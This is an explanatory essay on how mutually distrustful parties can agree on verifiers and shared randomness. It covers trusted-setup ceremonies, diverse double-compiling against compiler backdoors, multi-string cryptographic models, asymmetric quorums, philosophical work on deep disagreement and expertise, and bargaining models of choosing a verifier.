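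The weak point is step 3, where the landlord learns the result before the tenant does and can hang up and blame the phone if it is b. If they start again, the landlord's chance of getting result a rises from 50% to 75%. They could agree that anyone who hangs up loses, which removes the temptation but would sometimes punish an honest landlord whose connection drops.

In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that two parties who can only exchange messages can't completely prevent one of them from biasing a random result by quitting early. Suppose each side must end up with a result even if the other quits, and both must get the same fair result if neither does. At each point in the exchange, each side has a fallback result that it would use if the other quit. The two fallbacks are independent before the first message, so they match only by chance, but by the end they always match. Some message in between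 must therefore make a noticeable difference, and one side can quit at that point if it dislikes the likely result. Using more messages makes each one matter less, but the possible bias shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

Two people in the same room can avoid most of this by writing their digits on cards and turning them over together. People further apart may prefer a public source of randomness, such as sunspots or stock prices. Some cryptocurrency projects have used a hash of a recent block of transactions. Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues warn in *Snarky Ceremonies* that the *miners* who assemble those blocks can bias the result. A miner who dislikes a block's hash can discard the block.

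### Making a secret that nobody knows

Sometimes a number doesn't have to be perfectly fair as long as nobody knows the secret behind it. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, might one day let states monitor each other's data centres, and many of the shortest ones depend on public numbers, or *parameters*, that somebody has to calculate from a random secret. Anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs of false statements. In Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses such proofs to hide payments, a forger could create money undetected.

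Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, in *Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs*, show how a group can make the parameters together. In simplified form, the group starts with a public point G on an elliptic curve. Alice picks a secret number a and publishes aG. Bob multiplies this by his own secret b, and Carol multiplies the result by her secret c:

G → aG → abG → abcG.

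The secret behind the final point is abc. Nobody can work it out from the point, so recovering it would take all three people's numbers. If one person destroys theirs, the secret is lost. The real calculation is much longer because the parameters contain many related values, and each person has to prove that they used the same number throughout. For Zerocash, the design behind Zcash, each participant's computer would have to run for 14,124 seconds, or almost four hours.

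People call such an event a *ceremony*. A dishonest participant can stop it by refusing to continue, but the others can see who refused. Anyone can check the published record afterwards. Zcash held its first ceremony in 2016 with six participants. Later designs let people contribute one after another without staying until the end. A 2023 ceremony for the Ethereum blockchain collected more than 140,000 contributions.

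If two hostile states both contribute, each can rely on its own number, whether or not the other's was honest. A third country that doesn't contribute has to believe that at least one of them was honest and that they didn't pool their secrets, so it would do better to contribute too. The last contributor may be able to influence the final parameters slightly, as Cleve's result would suggest, but Kohlweiss and colleagues proved that this doesn't help anyone forge a proof in the system they studied, provided each phase of the ceremony has an honest contributor.

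A ceremony could also have protected Dual_EC. If several mutually suspicious governments had taken turns multiplying P by their own secret numbers to produce Q, no single government could have known e.

If a single authority has to produce the parameters, users might at least be able to prove that it abused them. *Towards Accountability in CRS Generation*, by Ananth, Asharov and colleagues, describes a method that requires the authority to hide a secret of its own in the parameters. If the authority later sells a service that uncovers people's private data, a customer can submit this secret in disguise and get it back in readable form. The readable secret is evidence for a court, because nobody could have obtained it without the authority's help. The method works for only some kinds of computation, and only if somebody finds out about the service. Other designs use parameters from several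 authorities and need only a majority of them to be honest.

None of this protects against a mistake in the instructions. Kohlweiss and colleagues recount that the paper describing Zcash's original proof system contained a small typo, and that the resulting bug would have let an attacker create unlimited money undetected. More honest contributors wouldn't have helped, because they would all have followed the same instructions. A flawed blueprint for the ten machines carries the same risk. The remedy is for each side to have its own experts check the design before anyone builds a machine or picks a secret number.

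## Must the parties trust the same thing at all?

Rivals who can't agree on one verifier could each bring their own and act only on results that pass both. Suppose two competing banks share a payment network, and a contractor writes the software updates for it. Each bank checks every update with its own staff and tools. Each wrongly accepts 1% of bad updates and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If their errors are independent, the pair wrongly accepts

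1% × 1% = 0.01%

of bad updates and wrongly rejects

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

of good ones.

Neither bank has to trust the other's verifier, or even see it. The gain from requiring both verifiers to approve an update shrinks if they make the same mistakes, just as it does when two corpora must both support a claim. If both banks use the same scanning tool, and half of the 1% of bad updates that get past one verifier also get past the other, the pair accepts 0.5% of bad updates, fifty times as many as if their mistakes were independent.

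### Searching for two flaws

A dishonest contractor will choose its bad updates deliberately. Suppose it wants to hide a back door, has copies of both banks' verifiers to practise on, and one trick in a hundred gets past each verifier. The contractor could find a trick that works on the first verifier in about 100 attempts, find one that works on the second in about another 100, and use both in the same update. Finding a single trick that happens to work on both would take about 10,000 attempts. The false proof that passed two Lean kernels in July 2026 similarly relied on a separate bug in each.

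A contractor who can fool each bank's verifier separately may not be able to fool both with the same update, because a change that fools one verifier may alert the other. The banks could also keep their verifiers secret so that the contractor can't practise against them. But a bank with a secret verifier can reject an update without giving a reason that anyone can examine. If the update makes it easier for customers to switch banks, the bank that expects to lose customers may keep claiming to find security problems, and to everyone else these claims look like honest mistakes.

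Giving everyone a veto gets worse as more parties join. If ten banks each wrongly reject 5% of good updates, at least one of them will object to

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of those updates. If eight approvals are enough, the figure drops to about 1%. But the network can then install an update that two banks consider dangerous, and those two have to trust that the other eight aren't careless or working together.

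### A compiler that hides its own back door

Separate verifiers cause fewer deadlocks when their outputs should be identical, because both sides can investigate any difference. Comparing the outputs can expose a kind of sabotage that nobody can find by reading source code.

A *compiler*, which turns source code into a working program, is a program too, and people usually produce a new compiler by running its source code through an older one. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described in 1974 how an attacker could exploit this, and Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made the attack famous in a 1984 lecture. The attacker alters a compiler in two ways:

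1. When it translates the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. When it translates the source code of a compiler, it adds both of these alterations to the new compiler.

The attacker then removes every trace from the source code, and each infected compiler infects the next. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (ACSAC 2005) reports that Thompson also demonstrated the attack by taking complete control of another system, whose owners never noticed.

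Wheeler's test for such a compiler, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The first step isn't enough because two honest compilers turn the same source code into different instructions. The program from the first step will therefore differ from the suspect compiler even if the suspect is honest. But if it is honest, both programs do the same job, so they should produce identical files when they compile the same source code. If the suspect contains a back door that its source code doesn't, the files will differ.

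Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, concludes that a match shows that the suspect program corresponds to its source code, given certain other assumptions. One is that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input, so a compiler that stamps each file with the current time will fail the test even if nobody has tampered with it.

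The second compiler can have flaws, even back doors, as long as none of them affects how it translates this source code. The test fails if both compilers have the same back door, so the second should come from people who wouldn't have helped the attacker. It should also have a separate ancestry, because a compiler built with the suspect one, or with one of its ancestors, could have inherited the back door.

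Each bank can choose its own second compiler without trusting the other's. A bank that finds a mismatch can hand over its compiler and instructions so the other bank can repeat the test. That makes it harder for either bank to block an update on a pretext. A match doesn't show that the source code is harmless, though, so somebody still has to read it.

In a mailing-list thread named after the dissertation, Evron (2009) objected that the problem continues above and below the compiler until people take something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can reasonably cover other components. The banks could include the operating system in the test and run it on computers with different chips. They would still be assuming that nobody had planted the same trick in all the computers, but this is a much weaker assumption than assuming that a particular one is clean.

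### Random strings from several authorities

For zero-knowledge proofs, which keep the data behind a statement secret, cryptographers can calculate how much trust two sides have to share. To send such a proof in a single message, the *prover* and whoever checks the proof usually need the same *reference string*, a long random number that somebody has to generate honestly, like the parameters that a ceremony produces. Someone who generates it dishonestly can keep a *trapdoor*, a secret that may let them forge proofs or extract the prover's data. In *Cryptography in the Multi-string Model*, Groth and Ostrovsky ask whether US government agencies would use a string generated by their Russian counterparts.

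Rivals could make one random string together in a ceremony, but they would have to organise it and take part. Groth and Ostrovsky propose that several authorities each publish a random string and that every proof use all of them. The authorities don't need to know about each other or the proofs, and the strings remain usable if an authority becomes dishonest after publishing.

Suppose there are n strings. Two numbers describe how many have to be honest:

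- t_s is the number needed for *soundness*, meaning that nobody can prove a false statement.
- t_z is the number needed for secrecy, meaning that a proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

The person checking the proof wants t_s to be low, and the prover wants t_z to be low. Groth and Ostrovsky prove that they can't both have their way, because

t_s + t_z > n.

This follows from the definition of secrecy, under which a proof reveals nothing if someone who didn't know the secret could have written an equally convincing one. Cryptographers therefore imagine a *simulator*, a program that makes t_z of the strings itself, keeps their trapdoors and uses them to write proofs without knowing the secret. Nobody can tell its strings or proofs from genuine ones.

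Now suppose t_s + t_z were n or less. If the simulator made t_z of the strings, honest authorities could still make at least t_s. The check would then reject the simulator's proof of a false statement, because enough strings would be honest for soundness, and accept its proof of a true statement, because that proof would look genuine. Anyone could find out whether a statement was true by running the simulator and seeing whether its proof passed. That is possible only for statements that people can easily check themselves, which don't need a secret proof.

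With three strings, t_s and t_z must therefore add up to at least four:

| t_s | t_z | Effect of one rigged string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Nobody can forge a proof, but the prover's secret may leak |
| 2 | 2 | Nobody can forge a proof, and the secret is safe |
| 3 | 1 | Someone may be able to forge a proof, but the secret is safe |

Suppose the strings come from American, Russian and Swiss agencies, and the Americans and Russians choose the middle row. Each side can believe the other's string is rigged, as long as both trust the Swiss string. If the Swiss agency drops out, two strings are left and the thresholds must add up to three, so one side needs both strings to be honest, including its rival's.

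If t_s + t_z is greater than n, any t_s strings must overlap with any t_z strings, just as any two majorities of a committee share a member. The two sides must therefore trust at least one string in common. This supports a weak version of premise 4 of the relocation claim, that both rivals must accept the trusted base. They don't have to know which string they share, because each only has to believe that most of the strings are honest.

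Groth and Ostrovsky also describe a case where t_s = 1 and t_z = n suits both sides. Alice wants to email Bob a proof but doesn't know which authorities he trusts. She chooses the strings, so she can pick authorities she trusts completely, and Bob only has to believe that at least one of them was honest. Adding an authority makes Bob more likely to find one he trusts, but it also increases the risk that one of them betrays Alice.

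In the American and Russian case, the two sides still have to agree on a list of authorities. If a close ally of Russia supplied the third string, the Americans would have good reason to refuse. But agreeing on a list is probably easier than agreeing on a single authority, because each side can tolerate some authorities it distrusts.

### One protocol for different beliefs

The same reasoning applies when parties name particular strings instead of counting them. Suppose the prover relies on the American and Swiss strings, while the person checking the proof relies on the Russian and Indian ones. They have no string in common, so no proof of this kind can protect both.

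In 2011, cryptographers gave a general condition for when parties with different beliefs can work together securely. It covers joint computations as well as proofs, and other kinds of setup as well as strings. They also found that parties with different beliefs can sometimes manage with less trust than parties who share the same belief. For example, if Alice and Bob each believed only that at least one of three strings was honest, their thresholds would add up to two, which isn't enough. But that belief is enough for Bob if Alice believes that all three are honest.

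Parties can also disagree about what kind of thing to trust. Goyal and Katz, in *Universally Composable Multi-Party Computation with an Unreliable Common Reference String*, consider n parties who compute something together from private data. Some of them may trust the reference string, and others may trust most of the participants. Goyal and Katz look for a single protocol that is secure against s dishonest parties if the string is rigged, and against t if it is honest. They show that one exists when s is less than half of n and

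s + t < n.

Suppose five companies want to calculate their average salary without revealing their own figures, and they choose s = 1 and t = 3. They generate two new strings from the original, and each company adds one of its own, for a total of seven. Groth and Ostrovsky's method then needs at least four of the seven to be honestly generated.

- If the original string is honest, the two new ones are honest too. At least two companies are honest, so there are at least 2 + 2 = 4 honest strings.
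- If the original string is rigged, the two new ones may be bad. But at least four companies are honest, so there are again four honest strings.

A company that trusts the string but suspects three of the others can thus use the same protocol as a company that distrusts the string but suspects only one. Two rivals on their own can't do this, because s must be zero when n = 2. If the string is rigged, an honest party then has no protection against a dishonest one.

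*NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS* (Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro, 2016) includes a design that two rivals can use without a third party. The prover's secret stays safe even if somebody rigged the string, so the person checking the proof can generate the string alone. The design avoids Groth and Ostrovsky's limit by making a strong extra assumption, roughly that nobody can produce a usable string without knowing its trapdoor.

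Bellare and colleagues prove that a system that keeps secrets when the string is honest can't also prevent false proofs when the string is rigged, except for statements people can check by themselves. So if one state inspects another's data centre, the inspector should supply the string. Both states would still have to accept the extra assumption, but neither can tamper with it.

### Naming whom you fear

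When more parties are involved, each can say which others it suspects. Suppose several banks keep a joint record of the updates they have approved. Each bank waits for confirmation from a *quorum*, a group of banks large enough to convince it, before it treats an update as approved. It can't always wait for every bank, because a dishonest one might never reply.

Most systems of this kind use one assumption for everyone, such as that fewer than a third of the parties will fail. *Secure Protocols with Asymmetric Trust* (Damgård, Desmedt and colleagues) lets each party list the groups it thinks might fail together. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) turns these lists into quorums. In the simplest version, each of a party's quorums is everyone outside one group on its list.

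For this to work, the lists have to satisfy the *B3 condition*. Take any two parties, i and j. Let F_i be a group that i fears, F_j a group that j fears, and F_ij a group that both fear. These three groups together must never include everyone:

F_i ∪ F_j ∪ F_ij ≠ all parties.

To see why, suppose party i goes ahead without hearing from F_i, and party j goes ahead without hearing from F_j. The parties outside both groups are the only ones that i and j have both heard from. If they are all dishonest, they can tell i that the banks approved an update and tell j that the banks rejected it. The condition guarantees that at least one of these parties lies outside any group that both i and j fear.

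Three banks can meet the condition even if A distrusts B, B distrusts C, and C distrusts A.

| Bank | Fears | Waits for |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A and C |
| B | C | A and B |
| C | A | B and C |

In the last column, any two banks have one bank in common, which neither of them fears. A and B, for example, both wait for A. A single assumption for everyone couldn't achieve this, because it would have to allow for the failure of any one of the three banks, and the groups {A}, {B} and {C} together include everyone.

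Suppose A and B are rivals and C is a mediator. A fears that either B or C might be dishonest, though not both, and B fears the same of A and C. C fears neither. The condition fails because {B}, which A fears, {A}, which B fears, and {C}, which both fear, together include all three banks. A and B might each act on what C says without hearing from the other, so a dishonest C could tell them different things.

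A second mediator, D, would solve the problem if no bank feared more than one failure at a time, because three single banks can't cover all four. It would also be enough for one of the rivals to trust C completely, since the two would then have no feared bank in common. But if C turned out to be dishonest, the rival who trusted it would have no protection.

Damgård and colleagues found that a weaker arrangement can work even with the original three banks. If C sends its message only to A, and A passes it to B, then C can't send the rivals conflicting messages. But this is less useful to B, who has to rely on A to pass on the message faithfully.

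The parties also have to make their fears public. Damgård and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because parties who wanted a single common assumption would also need to discuss their beliefs. Disclosure may be harder for states, since a government may not want to announce that it distrusts an ally.

### How much freedom the parties really gain

Cachin and Tackmann call an honest party *wise* if its list allowed for the failures that actually happened, and *naive* if it didn't. In the circle of three, suppose B turns out to be dishonest. A feared B, so it is wise and can rely on the banks it waits for. C is naive because it feared A instead, and it is now waiting for confirmation from B, which it can't rely on.

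*Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of reliance by *depth*. Every honest party has at least depth 0. It has depth 1 if it has a quorum made up only of honest parties, depth 2 if it has a quorum whose members all have at least depth 1, and so on. With B dishonest, A has depth 1 and C has depth 0.

Earlier methods for reaching joint decisions worked only if the parties included a *guild*, a group of wise parties that contains a quorum for each of its members. Amores-Sesar and colleagues show that whenever a guild exists, everyone could have used a common assumption derived from the individual lists without any party being worse off, so the parties gained nothing from being free to choose their own. They also propose methods that don't need a guild.

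*Symmetry all the way down* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) extends the result. For every task that needs depth 2 or more, a common set of quorums can handle all the failures that the parties' own quorums could handle. One such task is *consensus*, in which parties with different proposals settle on one of them. Separate quorums help only with simpler tasks, such as making sure that no two protected parties accept different versions of the same message.

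The common quorums come from replacing each member of one party's quorum with one of that member's own quorums. In the circle, A waits for A and C. Replacing A with {A, C} and C with {B, C} gives all three banks, and starting from B or C gives the same result. So for joint decisions, the banks' separate lists are no better than a rule that everyone must be honest.

This result applies to networks where messages can take any length of time to arrive. When messages arrive on schedule, as Damgård and colleagues assume, three parties who distrust each other in a circle can carry out joint computations without a broadcast channel.

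The 2026 result lets rivals calculate a common rule from their separate suspicions instead of negotiating one, but only if everyone knows everyone else's quorums. Amores-Sesar and colleagues leave open whether the calculation is still possible if a party can lie about its quorums or tell different parties different things. A bank that wants a deadlock could also claim to distrust every other party.

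Parties need compatible trust assumptions to work together, but Senn and Cachin (2025) point out in *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* that making those assumptions compatible already requires working together. The XRP Ledger and Stellar, two large cryptocurrency networks, let each computer that confirms payments choose its own list of others to trust. Researchers first thought that any two lists on the XRP Ledger had to overlap by at least 20%, then by more than 40%, and then by at least 90%. According to Cachin and Tackmann, the analysis behind the 90% figure also implies that the network could get stuck unless all the lists were identical. Companies and communities around both networks now publish recommended lists, and Senn and Cachin think the result resembles a centralised system.

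Senn and Cachin's own solution is a menu of assumptions that are compatible whichever ones the parties choose. Suppose the banks run 16 computers, one for each combination of four operating systems and four countries. A bank that worries about software flaws can prepare for the failure of all the computers with one operating system, plus a few others. A bank that worries about governments can do the same for the computers in one country. The banks don't have to coordinate their choices or persuade each other which danger is greater, but they do have to agree on the menu and on who runs the computers.

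## Does agreeing on a verifier only move the dispute?

The relocation claim is that agreeing on a verifier is as hard as settling the original dispute. There are two reasons to believe it. The first is that anyone who doubts a result can also doubt the verifier, then the grounds for trusting the verifier, and so on. The second is that each side wants the verifier that favours it, so the two sides may fight over the verifier as hard as they would have fought over the result. These reasons need separate answers, because two sides can be certain that two verifiers both work and still want different ones.

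Suppose two motor insurers, Northern and Southern, keep arguing over who pays when their customers collide. Each has a program that reconstructs a crash from photographs and skid marks and works out which driver was at fault. The programs often give different results, so the insurers want to agree on one.

### Needing a method to choose a method

Northern suggests trying both programs on a hundred old crashes. To score the trial, the insurers need to know who caused those crashes, and if they had a reliable way to find that out, they wouldn't need either program.

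Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, considers it one of the most important and difficult problems in philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* sets it out as two questions:

- What do we know?
- How do we decide, in a particular case, whether we know?

We seem to need an answer to each question before we can answer the other. A *sceptic* concludes that we can't answer either. A *methodist* starts with the second question, by adopting a method and accepting whatever results it gives. A *particularist* starts with the first, by taking some clear cases of knowledge and looking for a method that fits them. Chisholm was a particularist, though he found none of the three solutions appealing.

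A methodist insurer would choose the program with the better physics. A particularist would test both programs on filmed crashes, because both companies already agree on who caused those. Most rivals would probably find the particularist's test easier to accept. But if cameras mostly film city junctions in daylight, both programs could get every filmed crash right and still disagree about a collision on a dark country road. The filmed crashes also wouldn't satisfy a sceptic, who could ask how the insurers know the films are genuine.

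### Disagreements without a record book

Fogelin (2005) argues in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, that people can argue only if they already agree on a great deal, including how to settle disagreements. If two baseball fans disagree about which of two players hit more triples last year, they look it up in the record book. The book may be wrong, and someone could show that it is. But if one fan refuses to trust record books at all, the other has nothing left to appeal to.

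Fogelin calls a disagreement *deep* when it comes from a clash between the basic principles that people normally use to settle arguments. Both sides may be unbiased, consistent and careful, and they may agree on all the facts. His main example is abortion, where people can agree on when a fetus's heart starts beating and still disagree about its moral status. Stating the underlying principles doesn't help much, because each belongs to a system of beliefs that support one another. Fogelin concludes, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, that no rational procedure can resolve such a disagreement.

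If every dispute over a verifier were like this, agreeing on one would only move the dispute. But Fogelin doesn't think deep disagreements are necessarily common, and he points out that someone whose beliefs we find absurd may still be an expert on short-term leases. Similarly, two people who disagree deeply about religion can still agree on a surveyor.

Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, accepts that there may be disagreements that argument can't resolve, but suggests that they can be about a single proposition rather than a whole system of beliefs. The two insurers may find that their programs differ mainly because of one number, the grip of a worn tyre on a wet road. The dispute has then moved to a smaller question, and testing some tyres is much easier than arguing about every crash.

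Other philosophers doubt that deep disagreements are beyond reason. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that people can resolve them rationally, partly because both sides can suspend judgement. Henderson (2020) replies that this addresses only one reading of Fogelin, and that another reading is mainly about common ground. Suspending judgement also wouldn't help the insurers, since somebody has to pay for the cars. Wright draws a distinction that is more useful to them. Even if argument can't resolve a dispute, there may be another rational way to resolve it, such as a deal between two insurers who will never agree on which program is better.

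### Choosing between experts without being one

The insurers' directors can't judge the physics themselves, so each company hires an engineer, and the engineers disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson could reasonably trust one of two rival experts more than the other. He lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that each expert gives, and how each answers the other
2. how many other experts agree with each
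3. what third parties think of their expertise, including their qualifications
4. their interests and biases
5. their past record.

Laypeople usually can't tell whether the technical statements in an expert's argument are true. But they may notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other never manages to, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise. However, laypeople can easily confuse the ability to answer objections with polish, and companies can pay for a polished witness.

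The number of experts on each side can mislead too. Suppose ten engineers support Southern's program, but all ten repeat whatever its designer tells them. Goldman compares such a group to a guru's devoted followers, whose agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's opinion. Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general. The ten engineers' agreement might add evidence if, for example, they chose whom to follow after comparing several designers.

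An expert's past record is probably the most useful evidence for the insurers, because a claim can be too technical for them to judge today but easy to check later. If one engineer predicts that missing dashboard camera footage will show the van braking first, anyone can check the prediction when the footage turns up.

So the directors don't have to become engineers, and the regress from one verifier to the next doesn't have to end in complete understanding. However, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that such evidence reliably leads laypeople to better-justified judgements. Goldman also asks what one layperson should believe, whereas Northern and Southern have the added difficulty of reaching the same conclusion. If one director gives more weight to qualifications and the other to past predictions, they may both be reasonable and still choose different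 engineers.

### Stopping where both sides are content

One reply to the regress is that the parties only need a stopping point they both accept, even if nobody has proved it. For example, the two firms on the quay never asked for a proof that 3 + 3 = 6, and baseball fans don't investigate the people who compile record books. Nobody vouches for the last verifier, but that doesn't matter to the parties as long as neither side asks who does.

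This reply also shows a mistake in the claim that agreeing on a verifier only moves the dispute. A sceptic's regress casts doubt on every belief, including each side's beliefs about the original dispute. It doesn't compare how hard it is to choose a verifier with how hard it is to settle that dispute, so it can't show that the two are equally hard.

But an accepted stopping point lasts only until someone has an incentive to challenge it. Baseball fans accept the record book partly because they have little to gain from disputing it. An insurer about to lose a million may start to dispute whether photographs are reliable. *Disagreement, Commitment, Humility* discusses the view that arguments rest on commitments like these, which people hold without reasons. On that view, someone whose basic commitment is challenged seems able only to hold on to it dogmatically or to resort to something other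 than reasons. The author finds this conclusion unappealing. The insurers can at least ask for a commitment to accept photographs before there is a claim for a million.

The two sides can also accept something false. If both programs tend to blame motorcyclists wrongly, and neither Northern nor Southern insures any, the two companies may be happy with either program. The motorcyclists' insurers would then have good reason to object.

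### Choosing methods before knowing whom they favour

Lynch (2010), in *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement*, notes that people often can't defend their most basic methods of inquiry without using them. Someone defending their trust in memory, for example, has to remember occasions when it was right. Lynch suggests that people give practical reasons instead. He imagines a *method game*, in which players decide which methods their society should favour without knowing which ones will support their own views. This resembles John Rawls's proposal that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

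Players in this position would prefer methods that are repeatable, so that they give the same result in the same circumstances, and adaptable to many kinds of question. They would also want methods that are public enough for others to examine and widespread, so that people don't need a rare gift to use them. A player who might end up on either side of an argument would rather risk losing to an experiment than to somebody else's private vision. Lynch's *After the Spade Turns* (2016) takes up the same problem under the name of epistemic contractarianism.

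In *An agonistic response to deep disagreement*, Lagewaard (2021) criticises the method game and proposes an *agonistic* answer. Agonistic theories treat continuing conflict between opponents as a normal part of democracy, not as something a fair procedure should remove.

Real people know which methods support their views. Someone who relies on revelation can see that a preference for public, repeatable methods will favour laboratories, and may reject the game's rules for that reason. They would first have to accept the game's idea of fairness, so the dispute moves again, this time to what counts as fair.

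The insurers have almost the opposite difficulty. Both of their programs are repeatable, adaptable and public, and any trained assessor can use them. The method game would rule out a clairvoyant, but neither insurer wanted to hire one, and the game gives them no reason to choose one program over the other.

### A game with two verifiers

Suppose both programs are equally accurate. Each insurer still prefers its own because its staff know how to use it. If they agree on one program, its owner gains 3 and the other insurer gains 1. If they don't agree, both get 0.

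Each company names a program without knowing what the other will name. The first number in each cell is Northern's gain.

| | Southern names Northern's program | Southern names its own |
|---|---|---|
| Northern names its own | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Northern names Southern's | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Northern knew that Southern would insist on its own program, Northern would do best to concede and take 1. But each side hopes the other will concede. Game theorists describe this uncertainty with a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities such that the other cannot gain by changing its behaviour.

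Let q be the chance that Southern insists. Northern expects 3(1 − q) from insisting and q from conceding. It is willing to do either only if these are equal:

3(1 − q) = q, so q = 3/4.

The same is true in reverse, so each company insists three times out of four. They agree only when exactly one of them concedes, which has probability

3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.

When both companies compete for the better deal, each can expect a gain of 3/4. That is less than the 1 it would have got by announcing in advance that it would use the other's program.

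Tossing a fair coin gives each of them

1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2.

They can toss the coin by telephone by exchanging hashes, so they don't need a trusted person to do it. If the coin picks Southern's program, Northern still has a reason to accept it, because refusing would reduce its gain from 1 to 0.

The insurers had reason to fight over which program to use, but they have almost no reason to fight over which coin to toss to choose it, because neither prefers one coin to another. In bargaining, then, the regress from one dispute to the next can end as soon as the parties reach a choice that makes no difference to them.

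The coin toss works less well if the two sides aren't in similar positions. Northern might say that its program is more accurate and ask for a 70% chance, and the two companies would then be haggling over the odds. And if using the other's program meant a loss of 1 instead of a gain, each company would still expect to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1 before the toss, but the loser would do better to back out afterwards.

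They could avoid the gamble by alternating the programs each year, or by having the winner pay the loser 1. Either arrangement would also give each company 2. Averaging the two programs' verdicts is a worse compromise. If one program blames the van for a crash and the other blames the car, the average splits the bill equally, which would be wrong if either program was right.

### How a long future cuts both ways

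Companies that fail to agree can try again later, so each can hold out. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models states in this position. Two states first compete over which of two deals to adopt, and neither benefits until one gives in. Then they have to keep to the deal, although each could gain for a while by cheating.

If the insurers' gains of 3 and 1 now come every year, how long they hold out depends on the *discount rate*, r, which measures how much less they value a benefit for each year they wait for it. With a low rate, they care a lot about the distant future.

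A company that gives in today gets 1 a year from now on. If it waits, it loses that income for as long as it waits, but the other company may give in first. That would improve its income by 2 a year for good, which is worth 2/r today. Suppose the other company gives in at a rate of h per year. Waiting and giving in are equally attractive when

h × 2/r = 1, so h = r/2.

Both companies give in at this rate, so on average it takes 1/r years until one of them does.

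| Discount rate | Value of winning the better deal | Rate at which each gives in | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 25% a year | 2 years |
| 10% | 20 | 5% a year | 10 years |
| 2% | 100 | 1% a year | 50 years |

The more the companies care about the future, the more they value the better deal and the less they mind another year's delay, so they hold out longer.

A long future also helps, because it discourages cheating once the companies have agreed. Suppose either company could gain 4 by doctoring photographs before the other noticed and ended the agreement. For the company with the worse deal, the agreement is worth 1/r. That is 10 at a discount rate of 10%, so it stays honest, but only 2 at 50%, so it cheats. Fearon points out that parties who expect any deal to collapse have no reason to negotiate seriously. In that case, the two-year wait in the table would end in an agreement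 that neither company could rely on.

Better monitoring makes cheating less profitable because the other side notices it sooner. But better monitoring also makes agreements last, which gives the parties more reason to fight over the terms.

Fearon finds some support for this in studies of international negotiations, which often stall over who will back down and less often over fears of cheating. He cites Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, who found little evidence that such fears hampered the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. But Fearon cautions that governments with serious fears of cheating may never start negotiating, so studies of negotiations will tend to miss them.

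The waits in the table are also the longest the model allows. In other equilibria, one side may give in at once. Fearon assumes that only two deals are possible, but real negotiators can usually propose something in between, or may both see one solution as obvious. If each side knows exactly what the other stands to gain, models with unlimited offers usually predict immediate agreement. Otherwise, a side may still hold out to show that it can manage without a deal, and bargaining theory gives no definite answer for such cases.

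The insurers can shorten the wait by making the two deals more alike. If both sides stand to gain and lose the same amounts, the average wait is

(better − worse) / (2r × worse).

With gains of 3 and 1 and a discount rate of 10%, this is ten years. If the winner trained the loser's staff, so that the gains became 2.2 and 1.8, it would be

0.4 / (2 × 0.1 × 1.8) ≈ 1.1 years.

Fearon's model also predicts faster agreement when the benefits will last only a short time. The insurers might therefore choose a program for two years and then choose again. This would help less if using one program for two years made it harder to switch, because each company would treat the first choice as permanent.

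### Who pays for the verifier?

So far, the insurers have had two working programs to choose from. If no suitable verifier exists, someone has to build one, and it may never get built even if everybody would benefit. Bates (1988), in *Macro-Political Economy in the Field of Development*, makes this point about public goods, including new political orders. Once such a good exists, people can enjoy it whether or not they helped pay for it, so each is better off waiting for someone else to pay.

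Suppose a shared program would cost 40 to build and twenty insurers would each gain 5 from it. Together they would gain 100, but none of them would spend 40 to gain 5. If there were only two insurers and each would gain 50, either would gain by building it alone, although each would prefer the other to do it. Bates similarly argues that a few large firms find it easier to organise than many small ones.

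In *The New Institutionalism*, Bates (2014) criticises economists who assume that people will create an institution because they need it. The same objection applies to much of the case for shared verifiers. Showing that rivals would gain from a neutral laboratory doesn't explain who will write its rules, pay its staff and persuade the others to join.

Bates's work also suggests that the parties could get round the problem by using an organisation that already exists. He explains that political organisers in rural Africa often worked through ethnic associations because creating new farmers' associations would have cost more. Insurers could likewise use a university's crash laboratory. But an existing laboratory may have old loyalties, as the ethnic associations did. Those associations tended to ask for roads and clinics for their own group rather than higher crop prices, which would have helped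 all farmers.

### When moving the dispute is progress

Even if agreeing on a verifier is harder than settling one dispute, it may be easier than settling a hundred. Suppose it costs the two insurers 40 to agree on a program. Settling a crash costs them 1 with the program and 5 without it. After n crashes, they have spent 40 + n with the program and would have spent 5n without it. These are equal when

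40 + n = 5n, so n = 10.

After ten crashes they break even, and each later one saves them 4.

For a single crash, the parties would spend 41 to avoid spending 5, so the claim that agreeing on a verifier only moves the dispute is right and even understates the problem. But a single dispute can justify a verifier if it is large enough. If arguing about one fatal crash would cost 100, an agreement that costs 40 is worthwhile even if it is used only once.

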